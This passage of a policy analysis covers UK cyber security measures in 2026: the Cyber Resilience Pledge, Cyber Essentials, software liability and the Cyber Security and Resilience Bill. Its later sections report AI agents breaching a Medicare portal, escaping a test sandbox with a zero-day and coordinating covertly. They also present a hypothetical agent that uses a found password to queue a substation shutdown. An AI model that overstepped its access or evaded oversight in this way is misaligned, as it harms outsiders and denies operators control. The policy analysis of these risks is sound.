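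The government has not announced any new offensive action for the plan, though unnamed sources expect it to cover Horne's "far space".

### The Computer Misuse Act

The government also expects to use the National Security Bill to reform the Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's main law against hacking, though it has not said that the reform is part of the plan. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, even with good intentions. A researcher who spots a flaw by reading public government code is probably safe, but one who tests the flaw on the live service without permission may be committing an offence, even if she reports it the same day. Security researchers have long wanted a legal defence for this work, and Martin reports that some fear the proposed reforms would not protect them. A narrow defence could discourage researchers from looking for flaws that criminals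 will look for anyway, just as AI makes those flaws easier for attackers to find.

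## What businesses are asked to do and what help they get

Ministers want legal rules on ransoms but rely mostly on persuasion for everyday security. Large companies can sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge, and small ones can get cheaper certificates and free advice. The government has confirmed that the plan includes the pledge and £90 million for cyber resilience. According to Martin, it calls the pledge a central pillar.

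### What signatories promise

The pledge grew out of a letter that ministers sent on 13 October 2025 to the heads of leading companies, including all those in the FTSE 350 (the 350 largest companies on the London stock market). A company joins when its chair or chief executive signs the UK government's short *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026).

| Undertaking | What the company has to do | Deadline |
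|---|---|---|
| Make cyber security a board responsibility | Follow the Cyber Governance Code of Practice; put every board member through NCSC training | Training within 3 months, then every year |
| Join Early Warning | Register with the NCSC | 1 month |
| Require Cyber Essentials from suppliers | Register for an online tool that checks suppliers' certificates; audit the whole supply chain; have the board discuss the result | 2 months for the tool, none for the audit |
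| Report in public | Put the declaration on its website, then publish yearly progress | 2 months for the declaration |

The board undertaking makes directors responsible for decisions about cyber risk that might otherwise be left to IT staff. At a food manufacturer, the IT manager might decide alone to put off replacing an old ordering system for another year. Under the Code, the directors should know that the business depends on that system, decide whether to accept the risk, and make sure that staff have rehearsed working without it. A short course won't turn directors into specialists, but unlike most IT managers, they control the budget.

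Early Warning is the easiest of the three. The manufacturer gives the NCSC its internet addresses and domain names, which is free and takes about five minutes. The NCSC compares them with reports of malicious activity from public, commercial and private sources. If a report shows one of the manufacturer's machines contacting a server that a ransomware gang uses, the NCSC sends a notification, and the manufacturer's staff can disconnect the machine. Gangs often spend days inside a network before they lock anything, so the notification may well arrive in time to prevent that. But the NCSC can only report activity that is visible from outside the network, and staff have to read the notification promptly for it to help.

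The supplier undertaking is weaker than ministers made it sound. Jarvis spoke in April of companies that "demand" certificates from their suppliers, but the declaration commits signatories only to a "risk-based approach", and the board may exempt a supplier if it gets assurance in some other way. A company with 2,000 suppliers could require certificates from ten and still comply if it had audited the rest and the board had agreed. Signatories do not have to hold the certificate themselves.

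Officials can check whether a company has registered for Early Warning and the supplier tool. They rely largely on companies' own reports for the rest, since the pledge has "no formal assurance mechanism", as the UK government concedes in its information pack for companies, *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026). A company that misses an undertaking has to explain why, and officials may take it off the list. The founding signatories' first yearly updates are due around July 2027.

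### Who has signed

Besides the October letter, the cyber security minister, Baroness Lloyd, wrote to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses in spring 2026. The response at the launch on 7 July was poor. The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* reported 70 founding signatories, fewer than 15 of them in the FTSE 350, or about 4% of the companies that had received a personal letter eight months earlier. Another 20 were strategic suppliers to the government, which had invited them separately. The responsible department would not say whether signing affected their chances of winning contracts.

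Marks & Spencer, Aviva, Microsoft and Vodafone signed the Cyber Resilience Pledge at its launch. The outsourcing company Capita also signed, despite serious data breaches and a substantial fine. The Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover were not among the launch signatories, according to SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026). Harrods joined within two weeks, as one of 25 signatories added on 20 July, according to govdiff (2026), a website that tracks changes to government pages. Tesco and Serco were also added that day, but many of the others are small IT and security consultancies, which sell the kind of help that signatories need.

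The pledge had more than 140 signatories by mid-September and more than 230 by early November. The government designed it mainly for organisations with 50 or more staff, of which Britain has about 53,000. Even if every signatory were that large, fewer than one in 200 of these organisations would have joined.

Jamie MacColl of RUSI told The Record that most FTSE 350 companies probably meet an equivalent standard already, and questioned why they would go through Cyber Essentials when they often hold certificates with many more controls. But the pledge concerns their suppliers' certificates, so this explains less than it seems to. A certificate with more controls also doesn't guarantee that an organisation has the basic ones in place. A government-commissioned survey, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, a demanding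 international standard for managing information security, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

### What Cyber Essentials tests

Cyber Essentials is the government's minimum standard for organisations of any size. It has five technical controls:

- Firewalls, which block connections from the internet that the organisation does not need.
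- Secure configuration. Staff change default passwords and switch off services that nobody uses.
- User access control, so that each person has an account with only the access the job requires.
- Malware protection, which stops known malicious programs from running.
- Security updates. Under the scheme's rules, an organisation has 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, the organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it off, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a tester also examines a sample of the organisation's machines. Both certificates last a year.

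The 14-day limit looks slow now that the NCSC wants internet-facing systems patched within hours. The government is asking large companies to hold their suppliers to a standard that is less strict on patching than its own experts now advise.

Organisations earned 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, about a quarter of them at the Plus level, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). That is nearly double the roughly 31,000 valid in February 2024, when The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had one, a decade into the scheme. The share is still only about 1%, though most organisations without one are tiny businesses. Many more apply the controls without a certificate. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of all businesses and 61% of large ones said they followed all five controls.

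### Does it work?

Good evidence shows that the controls stop common attacks, but the evidence for the certificate itself is much weaker because careful companies are more likely to get one.

In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University took 200 known vulnerabilities and worked out whether the Cyber Essentials controls would have protected an organisation against each. Pye Tait reports the result as 99%. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, University of Bristol, 2024) gives 131 out of 200, or about 66%, as completely mitigated. The higher figure presumably includes partial protection. A 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms had a similar split, with 69% of vulnerabilities fully mitigated and 29% partly.

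A security company gave Badva and colleagues 50 confidential incident reports on real breaches, 45 of which had enough detail to use. They drew each attack as a tree of causes and marked where a control could have interrupted it. In one ransomware case, secure configuration might have kept the attackers from running their first tools, access control might have prevented the malware from creating new accounts, and a firewall might have blocked a remote connection.

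Across the 45 cases, the five controls could have stopped most attacks at the start. Once attackers got further in, victims often needed measures that Cyber Essentials does not cover, such as backups, monitoring and staff training. Backups matter even more if the law forbids an organisation to pay a ransom. However, the researchers made these judgements after the event and assumed the controls worked as intended. They had no group of certified companies to compare with uncertified ones, so they could not measure how much less often certified companies suffer breaches.

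Insurance data comes closer to measuring that. Among organisations with the same policy, those with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims in 2022, according to NCSC figures that Pye Tait Consulting cites. In a 2024 speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK government put the figure at 92% and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working".

Certified companies may make fewer insurance claims because they were already more careful. Suppose that each year 10 in every 1,000 careless companies make a claim, compared with 2 in every 1,000 careful ones. If all the careful companies and none of the careless ones got certificates, certified companies would make 80% fewer claims even if the certificate changed nothing. The controls plainly block some attacks, so they probably explain part of the difference, but the raw comparison is not enough to work out how much.

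Pye Tait's survey suggests that self-selection is a real problem. It asked current and former certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each control if they had never certified. Average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. These scores are surely somewhat inflated, and the evaluators warned of overconfidence. Certification did make a difference to one large business, which told the evaluators that it learned only through Cyber Essentials that it had 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their supported life.

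The most important claim for the pledge is that companies that required certificates from outside firms saw "up to an 80% reduction in incidents". The information pack links to one example, the wealth manager St James's Place, which required its partner firms to get the stricter Plus certificate. Self-selection is less of a concern because those firms had not volunteered, but "up to" means that 80% is the best result rather than a typical one. Among certificate holders surveyed by Pye Tait, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since using Cyber Essentials to manage supplier risk, and 57% found it too hard to tell.

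The government could now cheaply get much better evidence on whether certification reduces breaches. It has begun to offer free certificates to some suppliers of pledge signatories. If more firms apply than it can fund, it could choose among them by lottery and, a year or two later, compare breaches at the firms it chose with breaches at those it didn't.

### The £90 million

Jarvis announced "a new £90 million investment" in April 2026, and on 3 December the Cabinet Office promised £90 million to support the ransom payment ban. The government has not confirmed that this is the same money, but it very probably is, so adding the two figures would probably count it twice. The sums are identical, both descriptions mention small and medium-sized businesses and the NCSC, and the December release does not describe the money as new or additional.

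In April, the money was described as funding to boost resilience over three years through existing schemes, "including amongst" smaller businesses, with some for unspecified "priority areas". By December, all of it was described as "for small and medium-sized businesses". Either ministers have redirected the part meant for priority areas or the later wording is imprecise. The money is separate from the £154 million for cyber defences in the Budget.

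Divided equally, £30 million a year is about £107 for each British organisation with 10 to 249 staff, or about £5 each if those with fewer than 10 are included. The money can therefore pay for useful help only if most firms don't ask for it.

Firms with fewer than 250 staff can already get a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials, which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) introduced on 3 November. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) gives the reduced price as £80 to £125 plus VAT, which implies a subsidy of £240 to £375 per certificate. DCMS did not say whether the £90 million pays for the discount. If it does, £30 million a year would cover at least 80,000 certificates, more than the scheme now awards in total, so funding is unlikely to limit take-up.

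The fee is often the smaller part of the cost. A ten-person firm may have to replace old laptops or pay someone to sort out its accounts and passwords. For such firms, advice could be worth more than the discount. Suppliers that a signatory refers can get the certificate free, and some will also get help from an adviser. Any firm can book a free half-hour with an adviser. Jarvis said in April that the plan would cover help with Cyber Essentials, but the government has not said whether it will include the discount.

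Businesses can also get help from outside the national schemes. Business Quarter's *Britain advances restrictions on ransomware payments* (2026) lists regional Cyber Resilience Centres in England and Wales and equivalent services in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Kelly's *BT teams up with tech industry big hitters* (2026) reports that BT and other technology companies announced technical training for small businesses in November.

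### Growth, skills and the Manchester centre

Growth of the cyber security industry is one of the plan's three official aims, but by 6 December the government had not named any growth measure that the plan would contain. The best guide to what the plan might include is *A UK Cyber Growth Action Plan* (Cooper, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025), an independent report by a team from Imperial College London and the University of Bristol. It drew on interviews and roundtables with 93 people, including founders, investors and security managers. The government laid the report before Parliament in September 2025.

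The industry's revenue had grown by 12% in a year and its jobs by 11%. A later estimate, in an Infosecurity Magazine headline, put the market at £14.7 billion, which is also the estimated yearly cost of cyber attacks. But the participants thought that British start-ups took too long either to fail or to change course. Public research money came in small, scattered grants for early work, and applying for one after another could keep a founder from finding customers. Young companies also struggled to win a government department as a first big customer, which would have reassured other buyers.

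Cooper and colleagues made nine recommendations, including a national leader for cyber growth, similar leaders in places with strong cyber industries, and shared facilities where companies could test products without security clearance. They also wanted the NCSC to take on a growth role without neglecting its existing work. That would be harder now that it has Cyber Shield and NERV to build.

The central idea was a "virtuous cycle" in which companies that understand their risks buy more security, the industry grows, and better products make everyone safer. Fear of attacks can also drive sales. If attacks doubled, security companies would sell more and the growth pillar would look like a success. Higher sales are therefore weak evidence of better safety unless the number of breaches also falls.

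An AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence, part of the NCSC, is planned for Manchester alongside the action plan. It will train "the next generation of government cyber and AI experts", so private companies would benefit mainly when its graduates leave the civil service. The Treasury has not published a budget for the centre. NERV, Cyber Shield and the extra money for public-sector defences account for the whole £154 million package, so any funding for the centre from that package must be included in one of those three sums.

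The government's Software Security Ambassadors are companies that encourage software makers to follow a voluntary code for writing secure software. Fourteen more joined in November, including Thales and Capgemini.

### Promises or legal duties

The government's case for a voluntary approach is partly about speed. Ministers launched the pledge nine months after their letter, whereas the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill took more than four years to reach Parliament and is unlikely to take effect before 2028. Ministers can also revise the pledge every year as attacks change. A supermarket that requires certificates from its suppliers can reach hundreds of small firms that no regulator would have time to visit.

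Critics reply that the companies most likely to sign are those that least need to. A more basic economic objection is that a company bears only part of the cost of an attack on it. The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost the company about £196 million and the whole economy £1.9 billion. Suppose that a £50 million safeguard would have cut the chance of such an attack by ten percentage points. On average, it would save the company about £20 million and the country £190 million. A board that considered only the company's own accounts would reject the safeguard, however well the NCSC had trained its members. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee warned of a similar problem, which it called growing "private ownership of public risk".

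This strongly supports legal duties for companies whose failure would hurt many others, but gives little reason to impose the same duties on every small business. Cooper and colleagues suggested that the government consult on making Cyber Essentials compulsory. Ministers could limit such a rule to medium and large organisations, as they plan to do with ransomware reporting.

MacColl thinks Britain may be heading towards regulation. He described a familiar pattern in which officials consult, commission research, write a code, try a voluntary pledge and finally regulate. If he is right, a low number of signatories would help ministers who want a law, because they could show that they had tried a voluntary approach first.

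### Who should pay for insecure software

The pledge puts the work on companies that buy technology, but they cannot inspect most of what they buy, and a small firm cannot negotiate better code from Microsoft. In the Budget of 28 October, the government promised to accompany the plan with a consultation in 2027 on "how to tackle insecure technology at source" and on who should be liable for breaches.

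According to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026), one bullet point in a 166-page document was the first formal promise by a British government to examine whether software companies should be liable for cyber breaches. The Treasury has not said which department will run the review, when it will start, or whether the aim is to let victims sue, to impose duties that a regulator would enforce, or both.

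Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has pressed for change for years, arguing that the industry knows how to build secure products but the market does not reward companies for doing so. Buyers cannot easily tell secure software from insecure, so a supplier that spends more on security has to charge more for a benefit its customers can't see. The Business and Trade Committee wanted ministers to turn the voluntary software code into law, with penalties, but the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, says liability would stifle innovation.

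That objection is weaker now that the European Union has adopted its own rules. From December 2027, a company that makes insecure products could face an EU fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, Martin reports. British companies that sell software in the EU will have to meet those rules anyway, so the extra cost of similar British rules would fall mainly on companies that sell only in Britain.

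In a separate review, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposes to count software and AI systems as "products" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Its consultation runs until 14 January. The change may have less effect than it appears to, because the Act covers injuries and damage to private property. Unless Parliament widened the Act, a carmaker whose factories stood idle would still have no claim under it.

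The hardest part will be deciding what counts as fault, a question that stalled American proposals for years. For example, a supplier might publish a patch, and an attacker might exploit the flaw the next day to breach a customer who planned to install the patch within the 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows. The supplier sold a flawed product but repaired it, and the customer followed the government's own standard. AI makes such cases more likely, and it also changes what can be expected of suppliers. Nobody could reasonably blame a company in 2020 for missing a flaw that experts had overlooked for twenty years. If a cheap AI scan would now find the same flaw in an afternoon, a court might expect the supplier to have run one.

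## Preparing for incidents caused by AI agents, and changing the law

Ransom bans, certificates and defensive agents are meant to stop people who are trying to break in. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents got into other people's systems without anyone asking them to. Narayan's October speech included two measures in response, a plan for handling serious incidents involving AI agents and changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Later that month, the Budget added a National Agentic Security Unit. These measures accompany the National Cyber Action Plan, but ministers have not confirmed any of them as part of it.

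### The agent in the Medicare portal

Narayan's warning rested on a case from Australia, where Medicare is the public health insurance scheme.

- June 2026: An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare data portal. Muncaster lists the case among those in which frontier models hacked organisations during testing.
- June to September: The Australian government does not know about it.
- September: The government finally learns of the breach. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).
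- 12 October: Narayan makes his "likely, if not inevitable" prediction, which concerned an attack similar to this one, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The comparison with Australia makes Narayan's prediction narrower than it seemed in earlier coverage. *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* (Ingham, 2026) reported a warning about a major "AI-powered" attack, which suggests an enemy using AI to do a lot of damage. The Australian breach had no human attacker and, by the prime minister's account, did little direct harm. One badly supervised test could cause a similar breach in Britain, so calling one "likely" seems fair.

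### How an agent goes wrong by itself

Operators often leave an agent to choose its own methods for hours or days. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) described cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported over the summer. One agent used a zero-day to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days over a channel nobody had meant them to have. Some agents tried to get people to act for them, for instance by uploading malicious code to the internet.

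All of these cases began in testing or development, often under unusual conditions. Some operators had deliberately weakened the safeguards to find out what a model could do. Others had set tasks that were impossible under the rules given. Some had told their models that they were in a simulation, and the models continued to act as if this were true after they had reached the real internet.

Narayan concluded that the NCSC's existing advice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He also said that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards of their own countries. These findings are compatible because it was mostly the agents' operators who had failed to take precautions, while the incidents also harmed some outsiders who had followed the rules. This complicates changing the Bill, which places its main duties on the organisations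 that suffer incidents.

The criminal law does not fit these cases well either. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. An engineer who gave an agent a harmless task did not intend any unauthorised access, so a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone to charge.

### What a government has to be able to do

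Narayan told Parliament in October that when an agent causes a serious incident, the government must quickly find out what went wrong, contain the risks and support those affected. The Medicare case suggests that this is hard to do.

The portal's owner might not notice an incident, because it might see only a login and some requests for data, much like any other visitor's. The company running the agent can see more if it logs what the agent does and somebody reads the logs. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the Medicare breach "took months to be detected and disclosed". Better monitoring would speed up detection, and a legal deadline for telling the victim would speed up disclosure, though the deadline wouldn't help while the company was unaware of the breach.

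The government then has to find out whose agent it was. A victim's logs usually lead back to a cloud provider's address, where hundreds of customers may be renting machines. The provider can identify the customer, and the customer or the developer can say which model was running and what instructions it had. A British investigator would need contacts who can be reached at night at all of these companies, most of which are American.

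Containing the incident means stopping the agent and any copies, and closing the accounts it has used. The developer can stop an agent that runs on its own computers, but if somebody is running an open-weight model on a rented server, the government needs the hosting company to stop it. The Cabinet Office expects a major incident of this sort to "play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. A committee that meets the next morning may therefore be too late, so officials would have to agree beforehand who can ask for a shutdown and who can order one.

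The people affected need to know what the agent read or changed. Patients can watch for fraud if they know it copied their medical records, but doctors need to know at once if it altered them, which is probably more dangerous. British data protection law already gives organisations 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data to the regulator, but the 72 hours start only when the organisation becomes aware of the breach.

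The last job is to learn from the incident. When AISI discovered that one of its own tests had caused an incident, it stopped all the relevant work, investigated and published the results. According to Narayan, it is now restricting its agents' internet access, watching evaluations in real time and strengthening the barriers around them. That was a good response, but AISI was judging an incident it had caused. It is one of the three organisations now helping to plan the national response, and somebody else would have to investigate if it made a similar mistake again.

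### The National Agentic Security Unit

In September Narayan said the Defence Investment Plan would pay for a government capability to respond to agentic AI incidents. In October he told MPs that the government was taking "the first steps" and was still developing its plans with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Budget included a £40 million unit, which Martin describes as a response to AI agents "acting autonomously". This is probably the capability Narayan promised, although Martin does not connect the two.

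That description could cover very different organisations, because "acting autonomously" fits both an agent that accidentally gets out of a test environment and one that a criminal has released with the instruction to steal whatever it can find. The NCSC already helps the victims of criminals, so if the unit handled both kinds of incident, it would need clear rules about which body leads. In the first hours, nobody may know whether a person is directing an intruding agent. If the unit handled only accidents, somebody would have to decide that an incident was an accident before the unit could take charge.

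The unit's powers matter more than which department hosts it. If it could only advise, it would depend on the developer's goodwill when the developer had most to lose from being open. Giving it the power to demand logs and order a shutdown would require a new law. It would also need engineers who can reconstruct what an agent did from thousands of pages of records, and it would have to compete with AISI and the AI companies to hire them. Martin doesn't mention a host department, powers or an opening date.

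#### An off switch

In September, peers called for emergency powers, including a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Ministers were already exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, in the regulatory news service MLex).

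In October Richard Wainwright of Okta asked the government to consider kill switches as part of the Bill. "Everyone wants a 'big red button' to turn off rogue AI agents," he told Muncaster. Okta sells software that controls which people and programs can log in to a company's systems, so a legal requirement to be able to cut off an agent would help its business. The idea is still sensible, because cutting off an agent's login is quick and the victim can do it without the developer's help, at least if the agent is using an account the victim knows about.

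A switch would not have helped in the Medicare case until somebody knew there was a reason to press it. Using it also becomes more disruptive as people come to rely on AI. If the model behind a rogue agent also drafts discharge letters in 50 hospitals, shutting the model down stops the letters too. Officials could avoid that by stopping only the rogue agent, but they would first have to identify it.

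### What the Bill requires, and of whom

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which apply to essential services such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, and to some digital services such as cloud computing. It adds four groups:

- Data centres above a certain size.
- Large and medium managed service providers, companies that run IT or security for others. A minister told the Lords on 14 July that their deep access to customers' systems makes them an attractive way in, according to the record on Westminster Brief.
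- Large load controllers, which manage the flow of electricity to smart appliances. The threshold is 300 megawatts, as the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains. That is roughly 43,000 home car chargers running at once.
- Critical suppliers, which regulators pick out one by one. The government's examples include companies that supply diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies.

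Ingham cites the government's April 2025 estimate that there are about 1,000 service providers alone. All regulated organisations must manage the risks to their systems and report significant incidents. The Bill as introduced requires a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. These duties are separate from the ransomware reports planned for the National Security Bill. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that regulators may share what they learn with foreign authorities, and may tell the public if that would help manage an incident or prevent another.

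Central government is largely outside the Bill, which one written submission to Parliament calls an "accountability gap". The Bill covers NHS hospitals but would not cover a benefits portal run by a government department, so a British version of the Medicare breach could be outside its scope. The Government Cyber Action Plan applies to such systems, but it does not have the force of law.

The Bill has moved slowly:

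| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Rishi Sunak's government completes the core provisions but does not introduce them |
| 12 November 2025 | Introduced in the Commons |
| February 2026 | Commons committee |
| 14 May 2026 | Reintroduced in the new session, at report stage |
| 17 June 2026 | First Lords version printed |
| 19 October 2026 | Government tables its AI amendment in the Lords |
| 2028 | Earliest expected enforcement |

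The printing dates come from UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and the first and last entries come from Martin. If the 2028 date holds, the law will take effect a decade after the rules it replaces. If the NCSC's forecast is right, open-weight models will have caught up with today's best models by then, so the incidents that prompted the AI changes may already seem dated.

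### The changes ministers considered in October

In an October statement, Narayan named three things the Bill might do about AI and said they should help address loss of control as well as attacks.

The government wants a way to identify and report near misses, in which something dangerous happened but caused no harm. It also wants to reduce "AI-driven risk" in essential services. The likeliest approach is one Narayan described in September. He said ministers would consider clarifying the protections for autonomous AI in the Cyber Assessment Framework (which regulators use to judge an organisation's security), in a forthcoming statutory code of practice or in NCSC guidance. A water company might then have to show which systems its AI agents can reach and who can stop them.

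The third idea is to review serious AI incidents so that others can learn from them. A good model is the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which looks for causes without assigning blame, so pilots and airlines are more willing to talk. A reviewer who was also the regulator would learn less, because an electricity company that expects a fine will be more careful about what it admits.

The Cabinet Office describes loss of control as autonomous systems that "evade human oversight". That covers an agent that disables its monitor, but not one that enters the wrong system while nobody is monitoring it, even though the second agent is equally outside human control. If the law copied the word "evade", a company could avoid a duty by not monitoring its agents.

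### Would anyone report a near miss?

Suppose an electricity network company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. The agent is allowed to read the plans but not to operate equipment. It finds an administrator's password in an old file, logs in to the control system and queues a command to switch off a large substation, because that would let the work finish sooner. An engineer sees the command and cancels it four minutes before it is due to run, so nobody loses power.

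Under the 2018 rules, this event would hardly count as an incident, because an incident must have an actual adverse effect on the security of a system. The Bill widens the definition to events capable of having such an effect, which includes this one. But a company has to report an incident only if its impact has been significant or is likely to be. Once the engineer has cancelled the command, the company can argue that neither condition is met. Howse reported in September that the government had since broadened the test by widening the data that companies must consider. That might cover this case if the agent had read something sensitive, but it would not obviously cover a cancelled command.

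The Conservative shadow minister Ben Spencer had raised the problem in February, when he moved an amendment on failures of autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). Companies deciding whether to report such a failure would have had to consider whether it was new to their sector, even if somebody had prevented the harm. The cancelled command would count as new the first time it happened. If the same agent did the same thing at a second electricity company, the failure would no longer be new, but a regulator would still want to count repeated near misses. The second company also might not know about the first incident.

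In March, an MP asked whether the reporting criteria would capture new kinds of AI failure. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the Bill would bring in reports of more kinds of harmful incident, where they met the threshold. His reply covered only harmful failures, but by October he was also considering near misses.

Baker, of Palo Alto Networks, said compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the law defines an "incident". She also said it must come with "observability", meaning that somebody can see what agents are doing while they run. The table applies these points to the substation by comparing the Bill's ordinary test with two imaginary near-miss duties.

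| What happened | Bill's ordinary test | Near-miss duty for frontier AI only | Near-miss duty for any AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command runs and a city loses power | Report | Report | Report |
| Engineer cancels it; the agent uses one of the newest models | Probably no report | Report | Report |
| Engineer cancels it; the agent uses a year-old open-weight model | Probably no report | No report | Report |
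| Engineer cancels it, but nobody has logged the agent's actions | Probably no report | Probably no report | Probably no report |

The middle rows describe the same danger to the same city and differ only in the age of the model. A year-old model can find a password in a file. "Frontier" is a useful category for deciding which models AISI should test, but a poor one for deciding which accidents a power company should report. The definition would also change every few months as new models came out.

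In the last row, the engineer sees an odd command from an administrator's account, assumes that a colleague made a mistake and goes back to work, and no definition helps with that. Baker is right that companies need tools for monitoring AI systems, and the government's own account of the summer's incidents supports her. Palo Alto Networks sells such tools, so she has an interest in saying this, and she also warned against "heavy-handed regulation".

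A duty covering every agent also has a drawback. If 1,000 companies each had 20 minor near misses a month, regulators would receive 20,000 reports a month, and they could miss the one about the substation among reports of agents opening the wrong spreadsheet. A workable rule might depend on what the agent could have done with the access it gained, whatever the type of model. Companies could then count the trivial cases and report only those in which an agent reached something that could interrupt the service.

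### The October amendment

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, a week after Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering the matter. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that the amendment would help the government to understand how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them from recurring, and that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. The same package limits the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain could therefore use these provisions to warn Australia about a rogue agent, but apparently could not use them to warn Japan.

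Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece in UnHerd, describes much stronger powers. According to Smith, the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refused. The law could cover a company as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, and might also cover the developer of an open-weight model that somebody else had built on.

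These accounts are compatible if the clause mainly gives ministers powers and leaves the detailed duties to later regulations. In that case the amendment does not yet settle whether the cancelled command at the substation is reportable. Parliament can normally approve or reject such regulations but not amend them, so the clause's wording matters more.

Smith objects that there was almost no time to examine the clause. The government introduced it at the last stage where peers could make substantial changes, and Smith expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for scrutiny. The complaint is serious because a fortnight from announcement to debate leaves little time for the consultation that ministers had promised. Consulting industry afterwards can improve the regulations but not narrow a power that Parliament has already granted.

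The other objection is that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose access to them if it becomes a difficult market. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The figures make the risk plausible, but the delays predate this clause, so they don't show how many more it would cause. A delay also matters less to a water company that needs a safe agent than to a defender who needs the newest tool to find flaws.

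There is a good argument for extending the law to developers in some way. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and said that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm. The committee was more concerned with discrimination and privacy than with runaway agents, but its reasoning applies to agents too. The electricity company can limit what its agent can access, but it cannot find out why the model used a stolen password, and only the developer can retrain the model.

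Naming the developer as a critical supplier gives regulators a way to ask, though the written evidence to UK Parliament warned that the Bill lets them designate such suppliers without attaching any baseline duties. Designation also suits the substation case, where the company had chosen to use the model, better than the Australian one, where the agent came in from outside and the breach did not depend on OpenAI supplying anything to Medicare. To cover a case like Australia's, the regulations would have to apply to what a developer does in its own tests, whoever its customers are.

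## Who is responsible and where the money comes from

Dan Jarvis is responsible for the National Cyber Action Plan and runs it from the Cabinet Office, but he controls few of the people who must carry it out. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the police decide for themselves whom to investigate, and hospitals and power companies run their own networks.

Jarvis (2025), in *Keynote address to FT Cyber Resilience Summit 2025*, promised that the plan would have "defined roles and tasks for everyone involved". He thought the 2022 strategy had been too long, and vague about what the government would do and what it expected of business. Until the new plan appears, the best guide to who will be responsible for what is what each body does now.

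| Who | Task | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Jarvis, Security Minister | Leads the plan and coordinates other departments | Little without other ministers or a new law |
| Kanishka Narayan, AI minister | Policy on AI risk; shares the lead on securing government systems | Little without a new law |
| Liz Lloyd, cyber minister, and DCMS | National cyber security policy; help for businesses, such as cheaper Cyber Essentials certificates | Little without a new law |
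| NCSC | Advises, warns and helps victims; is building Cyber Shield and NERV | Nothing |
| AISI | Tests new AI models and their safeguards | Nothing; developers give access by agreement |
| Government Cyber Unit | Coordinates cyber risk and incident response across the public sector | Can step in on risks that many public bodies share |
| Government Cyber Coordination Centre | Shares warnings and coordinates the response to flaws and attacks in government | Nothing; departments make the repairs |
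| Home Office and police | The Home Office prepares ransomware law; the police investigate | The police can search, seize and arrest |
| Sector regulators | Enforce the 2018 rules on essential services | Can inspect, give orders and fine |
| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Leads wider work on AI's benefits and risks | No powers announced |

Lord Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid pandemic, chairs the taskforce. It reports directly to the Prime Minister, and Narayan described his October measures as first steps in the work it leads. That could make it the place where ministers settle disputes over AI. But Narayan gave it no budget and did not explain how its work would fit with the plan.

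### When the centre cannot give orders

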